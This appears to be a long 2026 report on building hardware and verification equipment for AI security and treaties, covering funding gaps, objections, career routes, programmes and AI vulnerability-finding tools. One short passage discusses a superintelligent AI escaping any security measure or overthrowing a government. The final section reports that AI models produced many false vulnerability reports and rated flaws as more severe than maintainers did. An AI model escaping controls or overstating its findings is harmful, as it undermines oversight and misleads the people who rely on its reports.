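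| Start-up, such as Irregular | Security products and services | AI companies and their customers, with investors covering early losses | Few customers want protection against a hostile state |
| University | Papers, experiments and trained graduates | Research agencies and philanthropists | Academics gain little from making a device easy to install |
| Government | Tests, standards and secret equipment | Taxpayers | Hiring is slow, and a rival state may distrust the equipment |

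A non-profit laboratory is well suited to developing equipment that two rival states have to trust, because it can publish the whole design. It can also work on a problem before any customer cares about it. Chaver gives the example of the Lean Focused Research Organisation (FRO), which develops software for checking mathematical proofs. An FRO pursues a few technical goals for a limited time and usually gives away what it makes.

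A contract firm doesn't need a mass market, since a single funder can commission a prototype. Officials can then see what is possible, and another company can manufacture it. But Amodo says it needs companies and governments to decide which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one. For instance, a device for showing that chips are only answering users' questions may be useless for showing that a training run used the agreed data. Until companies and governments decide, the firm may build a tool that checks the wrong claim.

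Start-ups have to sell, so they have to learn what customers will install. Chaver likes this, but warns that customers may want far less than SL5. Chaver thinks a start-up makes sense where partial protection is already valuable and early sales would make the final product cheaper or better. Proving which version of a model is running seems to meet these conditions, because businesses could use it now and the same records would help a treaty inspector later. A data centre without internet access probably doesn't, since most AI companies sell their models over the internet.

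Universities can work for longer than companies without a customer. They produced much of the work on proofs and recomputation at the AViD workshop, but a doctoral student who has published a method has little reason to spend two more years making it reliable. Governments can also wait longer for a customer. In Lucid's project, public money pays the attackers and a private firm supplies the equipment. This arrangement may be easier to set up than a new state laboratory.

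### Why there are so few buyers

No treaty requires anyone to install verification equipment, and domestic rules on training create few customers for it. Many of these rules apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, but Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out that enforcement depends on companies reporting their own totals, because no technical method exists for checking a training run. Investors have little reason to fund a tool for this while no law requires one, and legislators can hardly require it before it exists.

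Companies mostly buy the protection they need now. A frontier company loses money if a rival steals its weights, so it pays security staff to prevent that. It gains much less from proving that it isn't secretly training a larger model, unless its competitors have to prove the same. Otherwise, it would pay for equipment that reassures its competitors without getting the same reassurance about them.

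Economists call something a public good if people who did not pay for it can still benefit. Suppose a trustworthy device would cost $30 million to develop and be worth $5 million to each of ten companies and governments. Together they would gain $50 million, but none would build it alone, and each would rather the other nine paid. The design also has to be open for rivals to trust it, so the developer could not easily charge those who refused to contribute.

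Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple similarly argue, in an essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, that none of the usual companies has the necessary combination of skills, resources and incentives. They also expect the next few years of construction to supply most of the AI hardware in use for a long time, so equipment that the market produced later might come too late for that hardware.

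Ammann and Dalrymple compare today's AI market to the used-car market before the odometer, when buyers were reluctant because they could not tell how far a car had travelled. The comparison slightly weakens their case for public money, because the seller of a little-used car gains from proving it, and an AI company with a true claim should likewise be willing to pay for proof. Anthropic has promised to build a prototype that ties outputs to particular weights, which suggests that companies are sometimes willing to do so. The market is least likely to supply proof of something a company would rather keep quiet, such as how much computation it is using to train its next model.

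### "An orphaned problem"

Cankaya calls all this "an orphaned problem", meaning that many influential people have noticed it and could help solve it, but nobody has taken responsibility. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya says that verification had lacked people who would meet, agree on next steps and decide who would take them.

The Berkeley workshop in spring 2026 was an attempt to supply this. Its participants, about 40 in all, included staff from the Future of Life Institute, TamperSec and the AI Futures Project (a forecasting group), and several people attended in a personal capacity. They mostly agreed that the first things to build were devices added to an existing data centre and a closely guarded cluster of computers for re-running samples.

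Participants also concluded that small demonstrations built from off-the-shelf parts could resemble treaty equipment closely enough to be informative. The first steps are therefore fairly cheap, and most of the money would probably go on salaries.

Workshop participants also found that SL5's requirements for encrypting network traffic might conflict with the network taps, and discussed ways round this. Without this coordination, the people designing SL5 data centres and the people designing taps could each have finished a good system that was incompatible with the other's.

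Workshop participants concluded that shortages of talent, funding and coordinators were all holding the field back. Most of them would benefit from more funding, so their view is not independent, but the three shortages make each other worse. Funders hesitate to back a team that doesn't exist, and engineers won't leave good jobs to join a team without funding. Both decisions would be easier if someone had already settled which device the team should build. Money might therefore achieve more if it went to someone whose job is to assemble the team.

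### How much money is there?

Published funding amounts for verification are small. IFP has invited proposals on AI verification and evaluation and pays $10,000 for each winning proposal, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*. That is about two weeks' pay at the bottom of OpenAI's salary range for a host assurance engineer. IFP also helps winners find a team and further funding, which could be worth much more. The workshop's organisers gave no amounts for its research grants or for Coefficient Giving's incubator.

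Nvidia made a much larger offer. Dina's *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research* (2026) reported in October that the company had committed $250 million over five years, though nothing had been agreed yet. Nvidia would provide this as access to computers through its cloud partners, for AI safety research in general. Free computing would help researchers who re-run models or generate proofs, but it would do little for a tap designer who needs a salary and soldering equipment.

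Ammann and Dalrymple propose a public programme that would cost about $30 million over three years. It would develop a "guarantee processor", a small chip beside each AI chip that could check and, if its owners wished, enforce rules about how the AI chip is used. A case would detect tampering, wipe the secrets inside and disable the chip. The programme would aim for a prototype that works in a realistic setting, then leave industry to finish it using open specifications.

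If each engineer costs $300,000 a year, including equipment and overheads, $10 million a year would pay for about 33 people. That is at least twice the 7 to 15 full-time equivalents that Chaver's figures imply were working in the whole verification field in January. The $10 million is 0.3 per cent of the estimated cost of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre.

The essay offers two ways to organise the programme. One is to follow DARPA, the American defence research agency, which typically funds several teams to try competing approaches. The other is a focused research organisation, which would put everyone in one team and should be faster. A single team looks like the better start, because there are so few experienced people that three competing teams would mostly be hiring from each other. Ammann and Dalrymple reject the usual alternative of many separate academic grants, which they think would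 produce slow, scattered work with little bearing on the latest hardware.

The guarantee processor proposal would not fund what the Berkeley participants wanted to build first. The processor would go inside new AI hardware, while the Berkeley design uses separate devices in existing data centres. A government could fund both, but funding one would not cover the other.

### Do people stay away for good reason?

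The field could also be small because people have looked at the work and decided it isn't worth doing. Chaver lists several arguments for that view and calls them reasonable.

#### A state may be able to defeat any equipment

Leading intelligence services have broken into well-defended networks, so an engineer may doubt that any tap or seal would stop them. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on LessWrong, argues that a verification system doesn't have to catch everything, as long as any evasion large enough to matter is very likely to be caught and the equipment doesn't make the data centre less secure.

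As with sampling, a cheating state has to avoid detection every day, because the verifier needs to catch it only once. The verifier would lose that advantage if the state's spies found a hidden flaw in every tap, because the same trick might then work all year. This risk is a good reason to combine different kinds of equipment with inspectors, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence, as Amodo recommends, and it makes the hostile testing at Lucid more useful than another paper design.

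#### A superintelligent AI may get past any defence

Some people think researchers should work only on giving AI acceptable goals, because an AI far more capable than humans would escape any security measure. Chaver replies that security matters most if AI becomes dangerous before anyone knows how to give it such goals. Security is also less tied to one design of AI than some other safety research, and its problems are better defined, so progress is easier to recognise.

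Defences could be worth having even if they eventually failed. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, argues that companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can secure their weights and research secrets. Otherwise, he says, China could steal a superintelligent model while it was still developing, and its makers could no longer slow down even if they saw it going wrong.

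Christiano also thinks that, unless development slows, there is a one-in-three chance that an AI capable of overthrowing the government could exist within a year. Anyone who agrees has more reason to help protect today's data centres, or to build equipment that could be ready within months, than to work on projects that need new chips and several years.

#### Leaders may not slow down even if checking works

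The Berkeley participants disagreed about whether working equipment would change political decisions. Those who thought it might said that fear of a rival is the most common excuse for racing among people who consider the race reckless. Vice President JD Vance has asked whether China would also pause if the United States did, and Amodei has said that full restraint would need truly reliable verification. The argument on the other side is that governments currently seem to think the benefits of faster AI outweigh the risks, and that a network tap won't change their minds.

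Public opinion is more favourable to slowing down. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. The poll doesn't show that they would support a treaty or that their government would sign one. Many of them may be more worried about jobs or electricity bills than about rival states.

Verification equipment could still make an agreement easier to accept. David (in Somerville) argues that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and monitoring them with inspectors and satellites. With working verification, the data centres could be switched back on for permitted work. Politicians who would reject a full shutdown might accept that. Harack and colleagues similarly expect research now to make later agreements cheaper and less of a security concern.

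The value of preparing equipment in advance depends on how likely governments are to want an agreement. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that both governments will want one in the next five years, and that having equipment ready would raise the chance that it works from 30 to 60 per cent. Preparation then adds three percentage points to the chance of a working agreement, which would be well worth $30 million given what is at stake. Someone who puts the chance that both governments will want one at one in a thousand would calculate a gain of only 0.03 percentage points, and could sensibly choose other work.

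#### Stronger security may concentrate power

If nobody can steal a company's model, the company may keep its lead for longer, and its government may use that lead against others. A rival that can't copy the model might even attack the data centre. Chaver mentions both dangers but doesn't answer them in detail. They are harder to dismiss than the technical objections because they get worse as security improves.

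Verification could reduce them by letting outsiders check what the leading company or country is doing with its machines. Ammann and Dalrymple's design could also add to them, because a chip that won't train a model without a licence gives power to whoever issues the licences. A specialist who worries about this might prefer equipment that only reports, such as the Berkeley taps, to equipment that can also switch things off.

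#### How many people have these doubts?

Nobody seems to have measured how many suitable engineers stay away for any of these reasons. But many people in the industry appear to want tools for slowing down. Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026) reports that over 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed the letter of July 2026. If one signatory in twenty were able and willing to work on the problem, that would be 57 people, about Chaver's upper estimate of full-time equivalents for all of AI infrastructure security. Signing a letter is much easier than changing jobs, so this is weak evidence of how many would move, but it is better evidence that the field isn't small simply because people in the industry reject its purpose.

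### How demand changed in 2026

Outside checks on AI companies gained a lot of political support in the second half of 2026. In September, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei asked AI companies to let outside evaluators work inside them (McKay, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls for Pause in AI Development, Sort Of*, 2026). On 29 September, several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. On 3 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

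Illinois has gone further. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the state's new law is the first to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

The accord and the Illinois law will mainly create ordinary audit jobs. An auditor uses access provided by the company to read its policies and records, interview staff and test whether the controls work. Some auditors will need to understand security, so people who have protected model weights will probably have new employers to choose from. But neither measure calls for the kind of equipment that verification engineers build, which would convince someone who thinks the company has falsified its records.

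Auditors can also be too close to the companies that pay them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that AI safety claims still depend on companies' own tests or on assessors that the companies choose. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies, with money from an opt-in industry fee. This would make auditors more independent and their incomes steadier, but the jobs would still be in auditing.

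Talks between the United States and China could create far more work for verification engineers, but they haven't yet produced a rule to verify. After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The dialogue and the proposed incident-reporting system need diplomats and technical advisers but not network taps, because each country would tell the other what had happened.

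In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Independent checks could mean a questionnaire from an accountant, or a sealed computer that re-runs a sample of a data centre's work. The choice will matter a great deal to verification engineers, and people who understand the equipment could advise the negotiators before they choose.

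Audits might also create some verification jobs indirectly. An auditor who approves a model in March has no easy way of knowing whether customers are still using the same model in June. Proof of which version is running would settle that. At the AViD workshop, Koen van der Veen of OpenMined also described ways to let auditors test a model without receiving a copy, while keeping their questions hidden from the company. Auditors and AI companies will have to buy this kind of evidence from someone if the standards for the new audits require it, but not if a signed letter from the company is enough.

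## How do people enter the field?

People have come to AI security and verification from physics, chemical engineering, embedded software and carbon accounting, and there is no standard qualification. How much newcomers must learn, and how much they could lose by moving, depends mostly on where they start. The careers below come from biographies on the websites of employers, funders and training programmes, so they leave out people who tried to enter and gave up.

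### Mid-career hardware, firmware and security engineers

An engineer with ten years of experience already has the skills that take longest to learn. The MATS fellowship has a track for such engineers. According to MATS's *Systems Security*, strong candidates have come from technology companies' security teams, chip design, government security work, embedded systems and hacking competitions. Applicants need depth in security or systems work, while knowledge of machine learning is preferred but not required.

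These engineers usually don't understand how large AI models run or what an outsider would need to know about them. *AI Security Bootcamp Singapore* offered experienced security professionals a seven-day course on this in 2026. The first bootcamp, advertised in *Apply to the AI Security Bootcamp*, taught security to AI safety researchers over four weeks in London in August 2025. The difference in length fits the view that AI is quicker to learn than security, although security professionals may simply find it harder to get a month off.

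Guy (his public biography gives no surname), who leads the SL5 Task Force's data-centre project, already had experience in both security and AI research. According to MATS, he had looked for flaws in embedded devices, done low-level engineering for high-performance computers, and studied the geometry of language models.

Alexandra Souly, a software engineer working on cloud automation at Microsoft, needed more retraining. While there, she took a course from BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* describes how a grant then let her leave her job and take a master's degree in machine learning. After an internship at Berkeley, she joined the UK AI Security Institute, where she tests frontier models for signs of misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour their developers did not intend. Because she works more on the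 models than on the machines they run on, her career shows more about how an engineer can change fields than about what AI security requires.

A good first project would be to build a small network tap on an FPGA board, put it between two ordinary computers, ask a colleague to smuggle data past it, and measure how fast the data leaks. If the colleague can hide one bit in each packet by sending it slightly early or late, and the computers exchange 1,000 packets a second, the leak is 1,000 bits a second. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to steal, but a 256-bit encryption key would take about a quarter of a second. An engineer who published the circuit, the attack and the leak rate would give an employer much more to judge than a certificate would. MATS fellows do similar work. One group looks for hidden channels in network switches, power supplies and the chillers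 that cool a data centre.

Amodo, Lucid Computing, TamperSec and the frontier companies are the obvious employers. The main risk is leaving a secure, well-paid job for a small firm that may not find enough customers.

Engineers can try the work before leaving their jobs. 80,000 Hours suggests offering occasional advice to people who already research AI hardware policy. Heron, which specialises in information-security careers, gives individual advice and has run a part-time fellowship for experienced security professionals. The *Heron AI Security Fellowship* lasted four months, took 8 to 30 hours a week and required no experience of AI. It paid $1,000 to $2,000 for each stage of a project, so participants would have needed another income.

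### Students of electrical engineering or computer science

A student knows the theory but has rarely built anything that somebody else tried to break. Measuring power use is an inexpensive way to start. With one graphics card and a meter, a student could record the power used by several small open models and write software that uses those records to tell whether a model is being trained or is answering questions. The student should reserve one model for the final test, because an inspector would often face models that were not used to develop the software. An honest account of where the software fails would be more useful than a high score on familiar models.

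Weekend events are another way to start, and they are long enough for people to find out whether the problem interests them. Apart Research's *The Technical AI Governance Challenge* invited people to build tools for international agreements, and had a site in London and over 500 participants worldwide. The organisers advertised that verification mechanisms already "exist and work", which overstates how developed they are.

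Naci Cankaya, whose network tap designs appear earlier, entered the field through two mentoring programmes. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's profile, *Naci Cankaya*, lists a master's degree in physics from Aachen, followed by research on AI hardware and supply chains under Aaron Scher at SPAR and Mauricio Baker at MATS. Cankaya now works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also published Scher's proposal for halting dangerous AI development. The mentors may therefore have mattered as much as the training, since employers in AI safety rely heavily on personal recommendations.

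SPAR also matches newcomers with mentors for research projects. According to SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*, it accepts undergraduates, graduate students and professionals, and mentors often look for a technical or policy background. One participant, who worked on "Near Zero-knowledge Detection of Undesired Behavior", started an AI safety job at Google as the programme ended. The participant thought SPAR had helped, but SPAR chose which comments to publish.

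Robi Rahman, another MIRI employee, started in chemical engineering. Coefficient Giving paid for four months of part-time study and internships while he finished a master's degree in data science. He helped research and write Stanford's annual AI Index, then spent 2023 to 2025 at the research group Epoch AI, tracking the algorithms, money and hardware behind advanced AI. He now works on MIRI's technical governance team. His route would suit a student who prefers working with data to working with hardware.

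Likely first employers include Amodo, which has considered new graduates, and ordinary chip or network companies. A student who goes straight into a small research group risks never learning enough engineering to build a network tap, even if they learn enough about AI policy to discuss one.

### Academics in cryptography, hardware security and formal methods

An academic can often start without changing jobs. Coefficient Giving gives a professor's one-year sabbatical and postdoctoral posts as examples of what it might fund. Academics' specialist methods transfer almost unchanged, but many have less experience making a method cheap and reliable enough for a data centre's owner to accept.

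*Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* is a researcher's Manifund proposal for funding to study proofs of how much computation went into training a model. The researcher would work at LIP6, a computer science laboratory in Paris, and had already received about $60,000 from Coefficient Giving's transition programme for something else. An October 2026 assessment by the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 described the budget as modest and said that even a proof of impossibility would be useful. It also questioned whether proofs for the largest training runs could ever be cheap enough, and said the proposal had too few concrete milestones.

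Sampling suggests what a milestone could look like. If proving a training step costs 1,000 times as much as performing it, then proving one step in 10,000 would add

$$\frac{1{,}000}{10{,}000} = 10\%$$

to the cost of the run. That is already at the limit of what Cankaya expects companies and governments to accept. A cryptographer who brought the factor of 1,000 down to 100 could get the added cost to 1 per cent, or check ten times as many steps for the same money. A first project could measure the factor for one step of a small model and show which part of the proof takes longest.

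A hardware security researcher might enter the field by attacking a commercial tamper-detecting case and publishing a fix. A formal methods specialist could prove that the circuit in a network tap never reads past the end of a packet. *Applications open for the Secure Program Synthesis Fellowship* advertised part-time projects for such specialists in 2026 that emphasized working out and checking what a program is supposed to do. Apart Research and the nonprofit Atlas Computing ran the fellowship.

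Universities are the most likely employers, along with RAND and companies such as Galois and Lagrange Labs. An academic risks spending years on an elegant method that nobody adopts, and could reduce that risk by spending a month with the engineers who would have to install it.

### Policy and arms-control professionals

Negotiators and policy analysts already know how to write a definition that two sides can accept and how to get a government to make a decision, but they need enough technical knowledge to recognise when an engineer is overpromising. Mauricio Baker, who supervises verification research at MATS from Washington, asks for strong analytical and writing skills, good judgement and some knowledge of the AI landscape. He does not ask for an engineering qualification. *MATS Winter 2027 applications are now open* also encouraged people from nuclear policy, national security and US-China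 relations to apply.

An applicant could demonstrate most of the skills the job requires by publishing a draft rule, an engineer's attempt to evade it, and a revised version. For example, the draft might let the owner of a monitored data centre keep 2 per cent of its servers outside the monitored area for repair at any time. If the data centre has 10,000 servers with eight AI chips each, the owner could keep 200 servers, or 1,600 chips, where inspectors can't see them. The applicant could then revise the rule to limit how long each server may be away, or to require a seal on its case.

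Cecil Abungu moved from constitutional law into general AI governance, a field close to AI security and verification. He received his first grant from Coefficient Giving in early 2020 and spent six months at what is now the Institute for Law and AI and another six with a Cambridge research group on catastrophic risk. A second grant supports his doctorate in law and AI, and he also works to build up the AI governance field in Africa. He had a year of reading and seminars before he committed to a specialism, which would be just as useful to a lawyer interested in verification.

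80,000 Hours names four Washington think tanks where people already do this kind of work: RAND, CNAS, CSET and CSIS. RAND has its own technology and security policy fellowship. Technical people who want to try government can work in US agencies through TechCongress' *AI Security Fellowship*. Fellows prepare threat assessments, advise agency leaders and help write technical guidelines. A career diplomat would probably be a poor fit, because much of the job is explaining AI to other officials. Applicants can check the next closing date and the citizenship rules with TechCongress.

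Policy specialists' careers depend on politics more than anyone else's in the field. An election or a failed summit can suddenly end interest in an agreement, and a specialist who has moved to Washington for the work may have to start again on another subject.

### Founders

Some founders of organisations in the field already knew the subject and had built a team or a company. According to MATS, Lisa Thiergart studied computer science in Munich, did machine-learning research at Georgia Tech and was a MATS fellow in 2023. She then founded MIRI's technical governance team and became a senior director at the Institute for Security and Technology before founding the SL5 Task Force. Kristian Rönn worked on catastrophic risks at Oxford and then started Normative, a carbon-accounting company, before co-founding Lucid Computing, according to his MATS biography.

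Chaver wants founders with experience of leadership, marketing and sales, and the patience to keep changing a product until customers want it. Technical founders often lack the sales experience, so their best first project may be getting one data-centre operator to try a prototype on a single rack for a month. If twenty operators refuse, it would be useful to know why before anyone spends a million dollars on engineering.

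Investors fund this kind of work. Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* announced $80 million in funding and millions in annual revenue. But Irregular sells security services to frontier AI companies. A firm that only built treaty equipment would have far fewer buyers, and the main risk for its founder would be that nobody is required to install the device, even if it works well.

Several programmes let people try founding an organisation before they commit to it. BlueDot Impact's *Incubator Week* brings possible co-founders together for five days. Its 50 past participants have raised more than $10 million in outside funding, and one group is building an organisation to track undeclared AI computing for treaty verification. That averages over $200,000 per participant, but a few teams could have raised most of it.

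Constellation gives three to six teams six months of office space in Berkeley, helps them hire, introduces them to funders, and takes no equity. Halcyon Futures, a funder, supervises founders through MATS. Halcyon's interests include protecting model weights and using public information to monitor large computing clusters, according to MATS's *Ross Matican & Mike McCormick (Halcyon Futures)*. It expects applicants to have rough ideas and start building, not to arrive with a polished pitch.

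### Which programmes are open?

Two sources of funding for individuals accept applications year-round. One of them, Coefficient Giving, supports people in any country and at any career stage, for things like independent study, unpaid internships and degrees. One of its examples is a software engineer who spends three months earning information-security certificates. It aims to review applications within six weeks.

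BlueDot Impact's Career Transition Grants give $20,000 to $200,000 to people who will work full time on moving into AI safety or biosecurity. BlueDot has awarded 84 grants totaling $5.3 million, an average of about $63,000. It usually decides in about two weeks, and it wants evidence that an applicant has already started, such as a piece of research or technical work. It generally won't pay for a master's degree or doctorate, which it considers too indirect for most people, so Coefficient Giving is a better first place to apply for someone who wants to follow Souly's route.

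BlueDot can't send money to China, India, Russia and about twenty other countries. The restriction on China especially hurts verification research, which badly needs Chinese engineers.

Fellowships have fixed dates. The next MATS round that people can still apply for starts in June 2027, with a stipend of $19,200 and free housing. MATS also runs a residency for people with their own research plans. It offers up to 30 people a year a salary of $155,000 to $285,000 for 6 to 24 months, according to MATS's *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk*. The residency's main topics are the evaluation and oversight of AI systems, so a firmware engineer would have to make a case for their work. *Announcing the MATS Residency* lists March 2027 as the next application window.

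Coefficient Giving chose AI security for the first group of future leaders in its *Navigators Incubator*. That programme and the Cambridge hackathon had June 2026 deadlines, and neither organiser seems to have announced another round. BlueDot Impact's *Programs* lists the Deep Field Fellowship, a full-time course in San Francisco for newcomers to AI safety. It may suit people who missed those deadlines, but it covers all of AI safety, so participants would still need to learn about verification elsewhere.

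This was the position in early December 2026:

| Programme | Best suited to | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, transition funding | Anyone with a plan for study or a career change | Open all year |
| BlueDot Impact, Career Transition Grants | People ready to work on the move full time | Open |
| MATS, Summer 2027 | Security engineers, researchers and policy specialists | Opens on 17 December; runs from 1 June to 20 August |
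| *Announcing the MATS Residency* | Experienced researchers with their own plans | Reopens in March 2027 |
| BlueDot Impact, Deep Field Fellowship | Newcomers to AI safety | Runs from 1 February to 26 March 2027 |
| Constellation, Founders Residency | Founding teams | Closed for January 2027 |
| *Heron AI Security Fellowship* | Experienced security professionals | Last advertised round closed on 27 December 2025 |
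| *Secure Program Synthesis Fellowship* | Formal methods specialists | Closed on 31 May 2026 |
| Cambridge hackathon, listed in *AViD Workshop 2026* | Researchers and engineers exploring verification | Closed on 7 June 2026 |
| Coefficient Giving, Navigators Incubator | Founders and future leaders | First round closed on 16 June 2026 |

### Do the programmes lead to jobs?

MATS, which has the best published figures, reports that 75 per cent of the fellows who finished before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. That category includes both people who study how to give a model acceptable goals and people who build tamper-resistant hardware, and MATS gives no separate figure for its security track. Most fellowships have trained machine-learning researchers, so the 75 per cent is a poor guide to a firmware engineer's chances. Those could be lower, because verification has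 so few employers, or higher, because companies already want people with security skills.

The figure also can't show how many fellows would have found such work without MATS. If 60 out of every 100 would have done so anyway, the programme would have added 15 people to the field, not 75. MATS chooses its fellows from many applicants, partly for their ability and motivation, so some of them would surely have succeeded by another route.

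MATS surveyed former fellows in the third quarter of 2025 about what had helped them. Of the 123 who replied, 32 credited better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 new professional contacts and 21 a reference from their mentor. People with successful careers were probably more likely to reply. The published analysis also gives inconsistent figures for the share of respondents working at AI safety organisations. Its table gives 83 to 100 per cent, depending on the round, but its summary gives 50 to 80 per cent or more.

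The answers about contacts and references are still believable because they match what hiring managers have said about trusting people they know. An experienced hardware engineer might get as much from a good introduction as from three months of training. Heron's advisers and BlueDot's grant staff try to make such introductions, but neither organization has published how many security or hardware specialists later found jobs.

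### Industry first, or straight into the field?

80,000 Hours favours industry jobs for most people who have a hardware degree but no experience. It thinks the expertise that AI policy most needs comes only from years of studying or working with hardware, and that companies such as Nvidia offer the most useful practice. It is unsure whether hardware is the right subject for students with no background in it, unless they are unusually keen on it or likely to be good at it.

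80,000 Hours warns that engineers who make AI chips cheaper or faster may speed up the technology that worries them, and that high pay can make the job hard to leave. Besides saving, it suggests giving away everything earned above a fixed amount and staying close to people who share the original aim.

The main argument for entering the field directly is time. The SL5 Task Force tells prospective fellows that its technology will be needed within one or two years, and MATS lists at least three years of security or infrastructure engineering, or related experience, as essential for joining its group. A student who graduates in mid-2027 and takes an industry job would not have three years of experience until mid-2030. The Task Force is working towards data centres that, by 2028, could withstand attacks from the most capable states. Anyone who expects the critical period to come that soon has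 good reason to look for useful work now, even if it is less senior.

A small organisation can lose as much time as it gains, however, if its two experienced engineers have to teach a graduate how to design a circuit board. A researcher who designs a verification system can learn a lot from papers, but someone who has to build the tap needs practice with real equipment, so Cankaya's quick entry does not settle the question. Graduates who want to write specifications or analyse data can apply straight away. Those who want to build or attack hardware would usually do better to take a job with good supervision first, unless a firm like Amodo can offer the same supervision.

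For someone who works in industry first, a job on a chip company's security team or at a network equipment maker would teach more of the relevant skills than designing faster arithmetic circuits, and would probably do less to speed up AI. Agreeing with a friend on a date to reconsider moving into the field, perhaps after two years, would make it harder to stay in industry by default. A mid-career engineer who already has the experience gains much less from delaying the move.

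The pay cut also varies by program. MATS's winter stipend of $6,400 a month comes to $76,800 over a full year, not counting free housing and meals, while OpenAI's host assurance engineer earns at least $266,000. But Anthropic has advertised a four-month AI Security Fellow post at $3,850 a week, equivalent to about $200,000 a year. Engineers with families may still care more about whether they will have work after the four months end.

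### What if the field does not grow?

80,000 Hours thinks hardware skills are valuable enough elsewhere that people will have good alternatives if this work disappears. That seems right for most engineers. Someone who has built a network tap can work for a trading firm or a maker of network equipment, and an engineer who has written attestation firmware can return to a chip company. Cryptographers can work in the cryptocurrency industry. Chaver advises people to choose a problem close to what they already know, such as hardware security mechanisms for someone with a hardware background, which should also make it easier to return to their previous field.

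Knowledge of how to verify an AI treaty would lose much more of its value if no government wanted a treaty. A policy specialist could still use their general skills in export controls or nuclear arms control, but might have to rebuild their reputation there. Engineers can also become less employable if they stop building things. After three years of writing policy briefs, a circuit designer may struggle to pass a technical interview.

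Public work gives some protection against this. A network company can inspect a published tap design and see that it works, but a confidential report for a government doesn't help an applicant who isn't allowed to show it to anyone.

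## Will AI tools replace these specialists?

AI tools already do part of these specialists' work. They find software flaws faster than people can repair them, and in late 2026 they found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some widely used cryptography. People whose main skill is one of these tasks face much stronger competition than they did two years ago. People who can judge the tools' output are in greater demand, at least in software, where the evidence is best.

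### Finding flaws is getting cheaper

By 13 November 2026, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 publicly recorded software vulnerabilities for the year. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports both counts and quotes VulnCheck's Josh Bressers, who attributes "a majority of what we're seeing" to AI-assisted searching.

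The tools have improved quickly. On CyberGym, an academic test of vulnerability finding, language models found under 20 per cent of the flaws at the start of 2025 and over 85 per cent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

Attackers also use AI. Google's researchers counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, as Greig (2026) reports in *Google*. They found that hackers are getting better at using AI to work out which flaw a published patch fixes and attack anyone who hasn't installed it.

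That is a particular problem for verification equipment. Two states would inspect a network tap's code before accepting it, and they would have to inspect it again after any repair. If AI tools found a new flaw every week, the states would have to choose between constant inspections and leaving known flaws in place. This is another reason to build the tap as a small, fixed circuit with little in it to go wrong.

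### Checking and repairing flaws still takes people

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model to search important software for flaws. Anthropic also searches open-source software, whose code anyone can read, and reports what it finds to the maintainers. Anthropic (2026) publishes a count of these findings, which stood as follows on 2 November:

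| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Anthropic's models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Repaired | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without the outside review, so the rows are not a strict sequence. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step". If each of the 31,590 unreviewed findings took two hours to check, which is only a guess, the backlog would occupy about 35 people for a year. That is close to Chaver's lower estimate of 40 full-time equivalents for all five problems in AI infrastructure security.

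After removing duplicates and withdrawn entries from Anthropic's public ledger, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck counted 217 findings marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Anthropic's higher figure of 629 includes every reported flaw for which a maintainer has released a fix, even if the maintainer never replied (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*). Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data.

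Even on Anthropic's figure, maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. This may be partly because many reports were new. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) shows that Anthropic had added nearly two-thirds of the ledger's entries since 8 September.

Maintainers also spend time on reports that turn out to be wrong. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had assessed 34 of them by early November. Nineteen of those described no vulnerability, and six described minor ones. The outside firms confirmed a much higher share, 94 per cent, but they count a flaw as real even if it is a duplicate or a maintainer is unlikely to repair it. Claude also rated findings as more severe than maintainers did in an analysis that VulnCheck cites. It rated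 91.5 per cent of them as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent.

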